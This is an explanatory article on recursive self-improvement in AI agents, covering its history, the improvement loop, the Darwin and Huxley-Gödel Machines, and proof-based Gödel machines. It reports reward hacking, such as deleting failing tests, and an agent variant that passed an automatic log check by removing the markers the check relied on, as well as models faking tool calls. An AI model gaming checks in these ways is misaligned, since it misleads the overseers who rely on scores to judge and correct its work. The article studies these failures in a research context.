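# Recursive self-improvement of AI agents: what the loop would need and how good performance could be defined

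## What is recursive self-improvement of an agent?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself and, as a result, becomes better at finding the next improvement. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century. In about 2023, programmers began to build working parts of it from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The full goal is an agent that keeps improving at any task without human help and also gets better at improving. Nobody has shown such a system, though some people close to the industry expect one within a few years. Engineers do have working loops that improve an agent on a measure people chose beforehand, and much of the confusion around the subject comes from mistaking these loops for full recursive self-improvement.

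### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces more text using its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. If a programmer pastes in a faulty function and asks for a fix, the model returns its best guess and stops. An agent given the same task opens the project's files, edits a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again until the bug is gone or the budget runs out. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) say that a model called once is not an agent but becomes one when it runs in a loop with tools and memory.

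The code around the model is called the harness, or "scaffold" in some papers. *SIA* (2026), a paper on improving both harness and weights, lists the parts of a simple agent's harness: a fixed opening text that frames the task, code that carries out the model's requests to open a file or run a command, and code that extracts the final answer from the model's reply. Larger harnesses also include a memory of past attempts and a library of written procedures. Changing the weights means more training, which requires specialised chips and produces numbers that are hard for anyone to interpret. A harness is ordinary text and code, so a person or the agent can inspect it, and the agent can also edit it. This is why so much recent work on self-improvement focuses on harnesses.

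The improver is the part of the system that proposes the edits. It may be the bug-fixing agent itself, editing its own files, or a separate program. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. It usually means a model, its harness and an improver, taken together.

### How anyone can tell that it got better

A task is one piece of work, here repairing one bug in one project. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a way of scoring them, and the evaluator is whatever does the scoring. For bugs, the evaluator is usually a test suite, which is a set of small programs that run the repaired code and compare the result with the correct one. If the agent repairs 40 bugs out of 100, and then 46 after someone changes its harness, that looks like a gain of six percentage points.

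It may be less than that. Perhaps the new harness contains notes that help only with those hundred bugs. The usual safeguard is to hold out some tasks, say fifty more bugs that aren't used to choose between versions, and run the agent on them at the end.

A subtler problem is that people want software that works, and a test suite is only a proxy for that. An agent can raise its test score without fixing the bug, either by deleting the failing test or by writing a function that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs and nonsense for all others. This is called reward hacking. In a single attempt it produces one bad patch, but a loop that keeps every change that raises the score may write the trick into the harness, where each later version inherits it.

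Held-out tasks give only partial protection. They will expose an agent that memorised answers, but a harness that deletes failing tests will score just as well on new bugs, because the evaluator still has the same flaw. The problem can also arise without anything as crude as deleting tests. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work on reward models, which are trained to imitate human scoring. That work found that as a system optimises harder against such a model, the true quality of its output first rises and then falls.

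### When improvement is recursive

When an agent's patch fails, the agent may read the error and rewrite the patch so that it passes. The patch is now better, but the agent has not changed, so it may well make the same mistake again. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, do not count this as improvement of the agent, even if the corrected patch goes into the finished product, unless the correction also changed something reusable, such as the weights or the harness.

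Now suppose the agent adds a line to its own instructions telling it to run the whole test suite before submitting anything, and it keeps that line. This is lasting self-improvement, because every later repair benefits. But the process that produced the line is no better at producing new ones than it was before.

Recursion begins when a change reaches the improver. The agent might rewrite the procedure by which it studies its own failures, so that it groups them by cause instead of taking them one at a time, and in the next round come up with better changes to its harness as a result. Liu and colleagues write a round of improvement as

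$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\big(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\big)$$

where *X* is the thing under modification at version *k*, *Φ* is the feedback on how it did, and *I* is the improver. (Their improver also scores and selects the changes, jobs that often fall to separate code.) In ordinary self-improvement *I* stays the same from round to round while *X* gets better. In the recursive kind *X* includes the improver, so round *k* + 1 runs on a different *I* from round *k*.

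Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much they require. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) counts a system as recursive if it takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications and then uses the revised system. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) has the strictest definition, which requires the new improver to produce a higher-scoring result than the old one when both start from the same system with the same experience and budget. Only this definition separates a better improver from one that is merely different, which matters because a rewrite can easily make an improver worse. A great many systems qualify under the first definition, but *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*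 (2026), which requires the change to reach the improvement process, finds few among the robot and simulation systems it reviews, even though it doesn't require proof that the process got better.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good had described the core idea by 1959. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once people had a good enough machine they could set it to designing a better one, and he expected an "explosion" to follow. His more famous version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), starts from a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. The argument is hard to fault as far as it goes, but it assumes that the first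 such machine already exists, and it gives no reason why each step should be as large as the one before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good described feedback in the development of technology rather than a program editing itself, and that a whole research organisation of people, agents and computers could supply that feedback.

The idea of a self-editing program comes more from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a "seed AI" as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He expected it to start by improving small parts of itself, using clear performance metrics supplied by its programmers. This roughly describes the systems people began building two decades later, once language models could write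 usable code. STOP applied a code-improving program to its own code. Gödel Agent rewrote its own logic while running; it is named after the Gödel machine, a 2003 design that would accept only changes it could prove useful. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept archives of earlier versions to build on and used test scores instead of proofs. The more recent Hyperagents made the improvement procedure itself editable. Liu and colleagues note that in most of these systems, the outermost rules for searching for and accepting changes stayed as people had written them.

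### What the full goal asks for

To meet the demand for "any task", the bug-fixing loop would need more than additional benchmarks, because it has to score its own attempts to choose between them. Tests can check a bug fix and a proof checker can check a proof, but a business plan comes with no such check. Chen and colleagues find that training on self-generated data works where a program can check the answers and degrades where none can. Salvaggio argues that the recent leaps in coding owe much to training on automatically checkable answers, and so don't show that models are advancing in the other ways the full loop would need. "Any task" also includes tasks that nobody has thought of yet, for which no benchmark can exist.

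"No human intervention" also needs defining, because people can shape the loop without being present while it runs. They may have picked the bugs, written the tests, set the budget and chosen the rule for which changes to keep. Chen and colleagues sort systems by who validates a change. In some, a person reviews each one. In others, an automatic score validates changes while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. Most published work falls in the second group. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests a sensible rule that a system may depend on human infrastructure and still count as autonomous, as long as the claim specifies how much people do and where.

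The final requirement is that gains persist and lead to further gains. Making them persist is already difficult. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) collects cases in which early gains reversed, and others in which a system kept behaving correctly after losing the underlying knowledge. When one model sets exercises and another solves them, the two can also reinforce each other's errors.

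Feeding further gains is harder still, because each round of improvement may gain less than the one before. If the first round gains ten points and every later round gains half as much as the previous one, the agent keeps improving, but its total gain never reaches twenty points. In general, if the first round gains *g* and each later round gains *r* times the previous one, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below one and grows without limit when *r* is one or more. *r* rises as the agent gets better at making improvements and falls as the easy changes run out. In 2002, Yudkowsky compared the process to climbing a ladder and asked whether reaching one rung brings enough new improvements into view to reach the next.

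He warned at the time that nobody could infer exponential growth from the idea alone, at least in the early stages. The definition doesn't imply that each step yields exponentially more than the last as soon as a system can improve its own ability to improve, although the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, makes that claim in its entry on the subject. The same entry also describes an old dispute over what to expect in practice. Yudkowsky came to think that such a process should either level off or grow explosively, since anything in between requires *r* to be very close to one. The economist Robin Hanson expected many separate improvements to build up slowly, with no sharp break.

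### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish types of self-improvement by whether the measure of success is fixed. Bounded self-improvement, which they call "self-refinement", improves a system against a fixed external evaluator. The hundred bugs and their tests stay the same, while the agent may change anything about itself to score higher. This process converges, and outsiders can check its progress. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the process of improvement. It has no fixed external measure and is not guaranteed to converge. The bug-fixing agent might change which bugs count, rewrite the tests, or replace bug fixing with another goal.

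Whether improvement is bounded is a separate question from whether it is recursive. If an agent rewrites its own improver while the tests stay fixed, its improvement is both recursive and bounded. Bounded improvement can still be substantial. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that evolves programs using automatic scores, found faster matrix-multiplication routines that Google then used in its own AI infrastructure.

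Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind. The papers are a sample of the literature that one person classified, partly by keyword rules, and they don't include the leading laboratories' unpublished work. Even so, only a very large error would overturn this result.

Open-ended self-improvement is desirable because fixed measures become outdated. Chen and colleagues describe a failure they call frame lock-in, in which a loop is honest, stable and well grounded but keeps optimising something that is no longer worth the effort. For example, an agent might keep getting better at repairing a product nobody uses any more. The loop doesn't detect the problem because it is still doing well by its own criteria.

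An outside measure can reveal when a loop is going wrong. A system named A-Evolve-Training ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention, working towards an objective that people had specified. Partway through, its candidates reached record internal development scores but did not improve on the external target. The system detected the gap and began to count a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. This impressive self-correction depended on a second score that the system had not set for itself.

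## What would one round of the loop look like?

In one round of the loop, an agent attempts some tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts, and an improver works out what went wrong and edits the agent. The round ends with a decision about whether to keep the edited version. Programmers do all of this by hand when they tune an agent. When the process is automated, each step can fail in a way that the later steps don't catch.

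### The steps in order

The bug-fixing agent first needs bugs, each with tests that show whether a fix works. The bugs can come from a benchmark, from users, or from another model that invents them. If the agent already fixes every bug in the batch, it has no failures to learn from. If the bugs are so hard that no version ever fixes one, the results won't show which version is better. Some bugs may also be impossible to fix as described. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided such bugs by using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public Python projects from which people had already removed the unsolvable ones. Invented tasks come without that filtering, and Liu and colleagues warn that automatically generated practice environments may contain invalid states or inconsistent rules.

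The agent then tries to fix each bug. It reads the bug report and the project's code, then produces a patch and a log of every command it ran and every reply it got. A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. It may also run out of time or exceed the amount of text the model can take in. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the self-improving agent SICA broke down less than halfway through its budget because its requests had exceeded that text limit.

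The evaluator marks each patch as a pass or a fail and computes a score from the passes. Reward hacking can happen at this step, but a score can also mislead without any cheating. Wang and colleagues ran many tests in parallel and found that new agents often did very well on their first ten tasks, then scored lower as more results arrived. Easy tasks finish sooner than hard ones, so the earliest results overstate the agent's performance.

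The next step is diagnosis, in which the improver reads the log of a failed attempt and the test results, then writes down a likely cause and a remedy. A language model can nearly always produce a plausible explanation, but it may be wrong. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, where most changes start from one failure picked at random from all those of the agent being revised. If the diagnosis steered the change, the new agent should fix that failure more often than it fixes the others. Across 145 changes, the new agent fixed the chosen failure 12 times, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

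That result is discouraging, but the system requests general improvements, and this test would not detect a change that helped equally with every failure. Rong He also ran controlled experiments with small models. In one, showing the model the relevant failure raised the rate at which it fixed that failure by 20 percentage points. Even then, fixing the chosen failure did not reliably raise the score on held-out tasks.

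The improver now turns its remedy into an edit, which produces a new version of the agent. The new version may not run. In the main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, only 51.3% of new agents could still edit code. An edit can also work and still make no difference. Liu and colleagues point out that adding a tool or an instruction to a harness achieves nothing unless the model uses it.

The changed agent also has to be tested on the tasks. Checking only the bug that prompted the change would take little compute, but it would miss anything the change broke. By Rong He's count, a typical change in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench fixed about seven tasks out of 58 that the previous version had failed and broke about six that it had solved. These fixes and breakages mostly cancel out, so the loop has to detect a small net gain.

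The acceptance rule determines whether to keep a change, based on the old and new results. Requiring a clear gain every time rules out changes that would have led to gains later, but accepting any measured gain lets in changes that scored higher only by chance. Suppose eighty new versions are all exactly as good as the original, and chance moves each measured score with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the eighty will, on average, look about seven points better than the original. Liu and colleagues describe systems that guard against this with statistical tests or by rechecking tasks the old version passed. The original Gödel machine was much stricter and required a proof.

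Any version the rule accepts becomes a starting point for later rounds, along with its logs, score and flaws. If the loop keeps only the latest version, a harmful change accepted by luck stays in every later version until a later round removes it.

In outline, the whole procedure is short:

```
archive = [starting agent and its score]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent   = choose_parent(archive)
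    tasks    = get_tasks()
    attempts = parent.attempt(tasks)
    results  = evaluate(attempts)
    cause    = diagnose(attempts, results)
    child    = improver.edit(parent, cause)
    outcome  = evaluate(child.attempt(tasks))
    if accept(child, outcome, results):
        add child and its outcome to archive

final = best agent in archive
report final's score on held-out tasks
```

In the simplest loops, the archive holds one agent. In a self-improving loop, the `improver` is the parent itself or includes it. The agent usually cannot modify the functions that choose parents, evaluate new agents and accept them.

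### What a round can change

In the outline, the improver edits "the parent", which could mean almost anything from a single patch to the way the model was trained. The choice matters mostly because it affects how long the edit's effect lasts.

| What changes | Example for the bug-fixing agent | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | It rewrites a patch after a test fails | Until the task ends |
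| Memory and skills | It saves a note that one project's tests need a database, or a procedure for tracing crashes | Until something deletes or replaces the entry, and only where the agent looks it up |
| Harness code | It gains a tool that edits part of a file | Every later run of that version and its descendants |
| Weights | Training on its successful repairs adjusts the model | Until the next training run, or a return to a saved copy |
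| Training procedure | A new rule picks which repairs to train on | Every model that later goes through the procedure |
| The improver | It groups failures by cause before proposing an edit | Every later round that uses the new improver |
| The evaluator | It adds tests or changes how much each one counts | Every later score, and old scores stop being comparable |

Extra computation, such as writing ten patches and submitting the best one, also belongs in the top row. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* distinguishes this from changes to the system's state, some of which last only for a session. It also sets aside a third arrangement, in which a company trains a later model on stored logs from a working system, but the deployed agent doesn't improve in the meantime.

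Some systems don't fit neatly in one row. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. This changes the harness, but the change lasts only if the new tools are kept after the task ends.

Changes lower in the table have wider effects and are harder to judge. Running the tests shows whether a patch works, but finding out whether a new improver is better requires having it produce several agents and then testing them. Changes to the evaluator are the hardest to judge, because a rising score may mean only that the test got easier.

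### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine belongs in the harness row. Zhang and colleagues began with a deliberately simple agent that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only show or overwrite a whole file. On SWE-bench, the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed frozen throughout, so any gain had to come from the surrounding code.

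Each round produces one new agent. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score. This is a very lenient acceptance rule, and it leaves most of the selecting to the choice of parent. An agent that solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

and the system picks parents at random in proportion to these weights. The first factor rewards a good score. It is 0.5 for an agent that solves half its tasks and only about 0.05 for one that solves a fifth. The second factor shrinks as an agent has more children, which shifts effort towards agents that the search has not yet explored. Only an agent with a perfect score drops out of the draw, and every other agent keeps some chance, however small.

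Once the system has a parent, OpenAI's o1, a separate model, reads the log of one of the parent's failures and the hidden tests, which the parent does not get while solving the task. o1 writes up one general improvement as a feature request, and the parent implements it in its own code. Rong He notes that on SWE-bench, some rounds used a goal that the designers had written in advance, such as reducing the number of empty patches, instead of a failure.

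Testing is the expensive part. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so Zhang and colleagues tested in stages. They gave every new agent 10 tasks, mainly to check that it could still edit code, and gave those that could 50 more. They tested an agent on another 140 only if it solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive, so only the strongest candidates got an accurate score.

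After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The winning agent could view selected lines of a file and replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. It checked its patches and tried again if a patch was empty or touched only test files. It could also produce several solutions and have a model choose between them. A competent engineer would have thought of most of these changes, and a leading open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. The system was new because it reached its score from a plain starting point without anyone choosing the individual edits.

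The results on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, show why the choice of test tasks matters. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the fifty exercises that guided the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, even though it included the original fifty exercises. That gain is still large, and some improvement also carried over between benchmarks, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having trained for it.

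Moving the harness to another model gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The Polyglot agent had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, and when Zhang and colleagues ran it with either Claude model instead, it beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point. Some harness improvements seem to be good engineering in general, while others mostly compensate for the weaknesses of one model.

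One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

### What the ablations showed

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran two main ablations. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so the agents improved while the editor stayed the same. In the second, the system had no archive and always edited its latest working version. They also tried a version that kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

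| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (fifty tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive, the system barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve on Polyglot. This is the clearest of the three results. A loop that keeps only its latest version, good or bad, has no way to build on earlier successes.

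The other gap, between 50.0% and 39.0%, matters more for recursion. Zhang and colleagues take it as evidence that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. But the full run cost more than twice as much as either main ablation, and the public logs contain only one SWE-bench run of each.

Rong He checked directly whether better agents made better edits and found no sign that they did. The average edit in the full run raised the score by only 1.1 points. Rong He then simulated the runs with a mix of helpful and harmful edits whose average effect was zero, so any improvement had to come from the archive and the choice of parents. The best agent in the simulated full system typically reached 51%, and 90% of the simulations fell between 37% and 65%. With the fixed editor, the best agent typically reached 44%, with a range from 31% to 59%. Both observed scores are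 well within these ranges.

The simulations took their settings from the same runs, so they show that blind variation plus selection could have produced the results, but not that it did. Still, I. J. Good's argument needs the improver to get better, and a rising curve doesn't establish that if random edits can produce the same curve. Self-editing did have one advantage, since agents that edited themselves produced a working child 51.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did the editing. The improver may therefore have got better, but only at making edits that leave the agent working.

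In a smaller experiment, the loop went wrong. The model sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and its output without running anything. Zhang and colleagues set the system to reduce this and scored each agent with an automatic check of its logs. One variant reached a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on, without fixing the problem. Another scored lower but made real progress. The check's code was hidden from the agents while they edited themselves, which made gaming less common but did not prevent it. People had to read the two variants' code to tell them apart.

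### Why keep a weaker ancestor?

If the loop always built on its best agent, it would miss changes that lower the score at first but lead to better agents later. Suppose the bug-fixing agent gets a more precise editing tool. Its score might drop at first because its instructions still describe the old tool. A later edit to the instructions could produce an agent better than any before it, but only if the loop has kept the version with the new tool. The lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent includes two such dips, where an agent scored below its parent but its descendants went on to set new records.

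Noise is another reason to keep lower-scoring agents. Two agents that score 42% and 40% may be equally good, and their order could reverse on a second run, so discarding the lower one would remove a good agent about as often as a bad one.

An archive also lets the system try the same idea more than once, whereas a loop with a single line of descent is limited to the first version it writes. Zhang and colleagues found that different attempts to build a finer-grained editing tool led to very different scores.

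This doesn't show which weak agents are worth returning to. Most aren't, and each child costs money to make and test. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify using their scores and how many children they have, but not how well those children performed.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses that missing information. Wang and colleagues borrow the biological term "clade" for an agent and all its descendants. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. This is close to what a self-improving loop should select for, since an agent that is poor at fixing bugs might still produce excellent descendants.

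Nobody can know this value in the middle of a search, so the system estimates it by pooling test results. If *s* is the number of tasks an agent has passed, *f* the number it has failed, and *C*(*a*) the clade of agent *a*, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{b \in C(a)} s(b)}{\sum_{b \in C(a)} \big(s(b) + f(b)\big)}$$

Suppose the archive holds agents A and B, each with two working children, and every agent has attempted the same 100 bugs.

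| | Own passes | Children's passes | Darwin weight | Pooled success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 38 and 35 | 0.167 | 123 of 300, or 41% |
| Agent B | 40 | 52 and 55 | 0.090 | 147 of 300, or 49% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is nearly twice as likely to choose A as B, because A has the higher score. It penalizes both agents equally for having two children, regardless of how well those children scored. The Huxley-Gödel Machine prefers B, because B's children scored higher than B while A's scored lower than A.

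For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near that agent's pooled success rate, then edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when there are fewer test results. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives candidates with uncertain success rates a chance of being selected. With the numbers above, B would beat A in about 98% of draws early in a run. The children are candidates too, and both rules would rate B's better child above either parent. The rules differ over whether A or B should get further attempts.

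The estimate is an average over the clade, but the quantity it estimates depends on the clade's best agent. A clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones could therefore look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more tests to agents that are doing well, so that those agents count for more in the average. An agent with no children is judged only on its own results, so the method gives no extra information about how good its descendants might be.

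The other change is to decide separately when to create a new agent and when to test an existing one. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs each working child through its first batches of tasks, even if the child keeps failing them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time to whichever agent looks worth testing, and creates a new agent only when the number of tests has grown enough. At the paper's settings, 800 tests allow roughly 55 agents.

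To test whether pooled success predicts good descendants, Wang and colleagues compared each estimate for an agent with the best score among its descendants in finished searches. They left out the branch containing the best descendant because including it would have given away the answer. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the pooled estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant score. The agents' own scores had correlations of 0.44 in SICA's search and 0.28 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the pooled estimate's correlation falls to 0.51 and its lead is modest, although on Polyglot the lead is large with or without weighting.

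In a direct comparison, all three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks, and each could run up to 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. The top two differ by only two tasks, which is too small a gap to settle which finds better agents. The difference in computing time is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

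A larger run gives better evidence that the gains are real. Across 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on bugs it had never seen, taken from a related benchmark after removing any that were also in the first. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by human engineers, running on the same model.

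Later systems have changed the search again. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combine changes from separate branches of the family tree, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent. AIDE² improves an AI research agent. Unlike Hyperagents, it kept its outer improver fixed during its main run.

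## Can an agent prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

In principle, an agent can prove that some changes to itself are improvements. Requiring a proof would be a better rule for accepting changes than relying on a test score, which may reflect luck or cheating. But a proof covers only a goal and a world described in formal logic, and nobody knows how to describe a programmer's job that way. There are also correct theorems about how reliable any automatic rule for accepting changes can be, but it is easy to read too much into them.

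### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design for self-improvement by proof, a computer that runs two programs side by side. The first is a problem solver, which does the work and may be bad at it. The second is a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites of the machine's software that provably make the machine more successful. A rewrite can change any of the software, including the proof searcher. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves, much as the machine's proofs are about the machine itself.

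To prove anything about itself, the machine needs axioms, which are statements it may use without proof.

| Axioms | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory |
| Reward | What actions cost, and which inputs count as reward or punishment |
| Environment | What is known about how the world responds to the machine |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols |
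| Initial state | The software the machine starts with, including the proof searcher |
| Utility | The overall goal |

It may sound circular for software to contain a full description of itself, but programs that print their own code already do this.

The usual goal is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

$$u(s, \mathrm{Env}) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, \mathrm{Env}\right]$$

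Here *s* is the machine's current state, *Env* is the state of its environment, *r*(*τ*) is the reward at step *τ*, and *T* is the last step. *E* is the expected value, given a probability distribution *μ* over how the environment might behave. The formula accounts for the time the machine spends searching for proofs, since it could have spent that time earning reward.

The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs, rather than trying proofs one at a time. It gives each program *w* a share of the time in proportion to a probability *P*(*w*) fixed in advance, with shorter programs getting more. If some program would find the needed proof in *f* steps, the search finds one in roughly *f*/*P*(*w*) steps at most. This guarantee is good in theory, but with ten possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the search could take a hundred billion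 billion times as long as that program would alone.

Before the machine runs a rewrite, it must prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

$$u[\text{switch at time } t_1] \;>\; u[\text{do not switch at time } t_1]$$

If the machine doesn't switch, it goes on searching and may find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of everything the searcher might still find, and a rewrite passes only if making it now beats waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but it is the best choice only relative to the machine's own searcher, axioms and goal. The result also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction.

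The same theorem also covers recursive improvement. Utility counts all future reward, including reward from later rewrites, so a proof that a rewrite is useful already accounts for its effect on the machine's ability to improve further. The machine therefore needs no hierarchy of separate improvers, each improving the one below it.

Some of these proofs could be short. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine only has to prove that the change will save more time over the machine's life than it takes to make. It doesn't have to calculate how much reward the change will bring.

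### What a person has to write down first

A person has to supply every row of the table before the machine starts. The hardware axioms would be straightforward but tedious to write. The environment axioms are much harder. For the bug-fixing agent, they would have to cover the software projects, the bug reports and the people who write them. Schmidhuber allows very weak assumptions, such as that the environment follows some unknown distribution that a computer could calculate. But weaker assumptions about the environment let the machine prove less about how a rewrite will perform there.

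The utility function matters most, because every proof refers to it. The machine can rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber uses this to answer the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus goal that promises huge rewards. The answer is good if the original goal was right, but the same rule also protects a wrong goal from being corrected.

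Suppose the bug-fixing agent's reward is the share of tests that pass. Deleting a failing test raises that share, so the agent could validly prove that a rewrite which deletes failing tests is useful, even though this would be reward hacking.

### Why it has stayed on paper

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. An agent built on a language model would currently have to ignore nearly all improvements. The initial-state axioms would list billions of weights, and the target theorem would state how an edit to the harness changes the agent's expected success with real users. No known mathematics can derive that change from the weights, so engineers measure it.

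*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps part of the guarantee by replacing the proof with a statistical test. The user sets a limit on the chance of accepting any change that isn't an improvement over the whole run, and the method divides this allowance among the tests. With a total allowance of 5%, for example, the first test might get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5% however long the loop runs. Later tests therefore need stronger evidence, which takes more work to gather and causes the loop to miss small gains. The guarantee also depends on each test being statistically valid and applies only to the measure the user chose.

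Finding proofs was a serious obstacle in 2003, but it is getting easier. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that language models can now propose changes to a system together with proofs, which a small trusted program checks. Amin's example is a programming language that can change its own rules while running. One proposed change makes a number placed in front of other numbers multiply them, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24. Lean, a proof-checking system, confirms that everything that worked before still gives the same result, and the system accepts the change. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result because it has no such proof.

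These proofs show that a change preserves existing behaviour, which is much easier to state than "this agent is now better at its job". They could still be valuable in a self-improving loop, because a typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine broke almost as many tasks as it fixed. But a proof can protect only behaviour that someone has specified exactly, and most of what a coding agent does isn't specified that precisely.

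### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Even with a perfect description of the world, an agent that acts on proofs has trouble approving a successor that does the same. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in work on "tiling agents", which build successors that are similar to themselves and build similar successors in turn. They called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

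In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a simple agent to explain the problem. The agent has a default action, and it takes another action only if it has a proof, in some formal system *T*, that that action is at least as good. Anyone who believes that *T* proves only true statements can see that this agent never does worse than its default.

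Now suppose the agent considers a faster version of itself that also acts on proofs in *T*. To approve it by the same argument, the agent must prove within *T* that whatever the successor proves is true. Write □*φ* for "*T* proves *φ*". The agent then needs

$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every statement *φ* the successor might act on. Löb's theorem is that *T* can prove this only for statements *φ* that it already proves outright.

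The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *φ*". If *T* proves *L*, it also proves that it proves *L*, and the two together give *φ*. This reasoning works inside *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *φ*". Suppose *T* also proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*". Then *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *φ*", which is equivalent to *L*. So *T* proves *L*, and therefore *φ*. A system that could prove this assumption for every *φ* could thus prove anything, including that 0 equals 1.

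This means the agent can't use the obvious argument to approve even an obviously safe rewrite. One workaround is for each successor to use a weaker formal system than its parent, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that starts with a system seven levels above the standard axioms of mathematics. It can justify only seven rewrites before it runs out of levels.

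Fallenstein and Soares also describe a more promising method, which uses an infinite series of formal systems. Each system proves that the next is sound, but only for statements of a restricted form, such as "for every time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world by *t*." An agent using this series can justify rewrites indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares still consider finding a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

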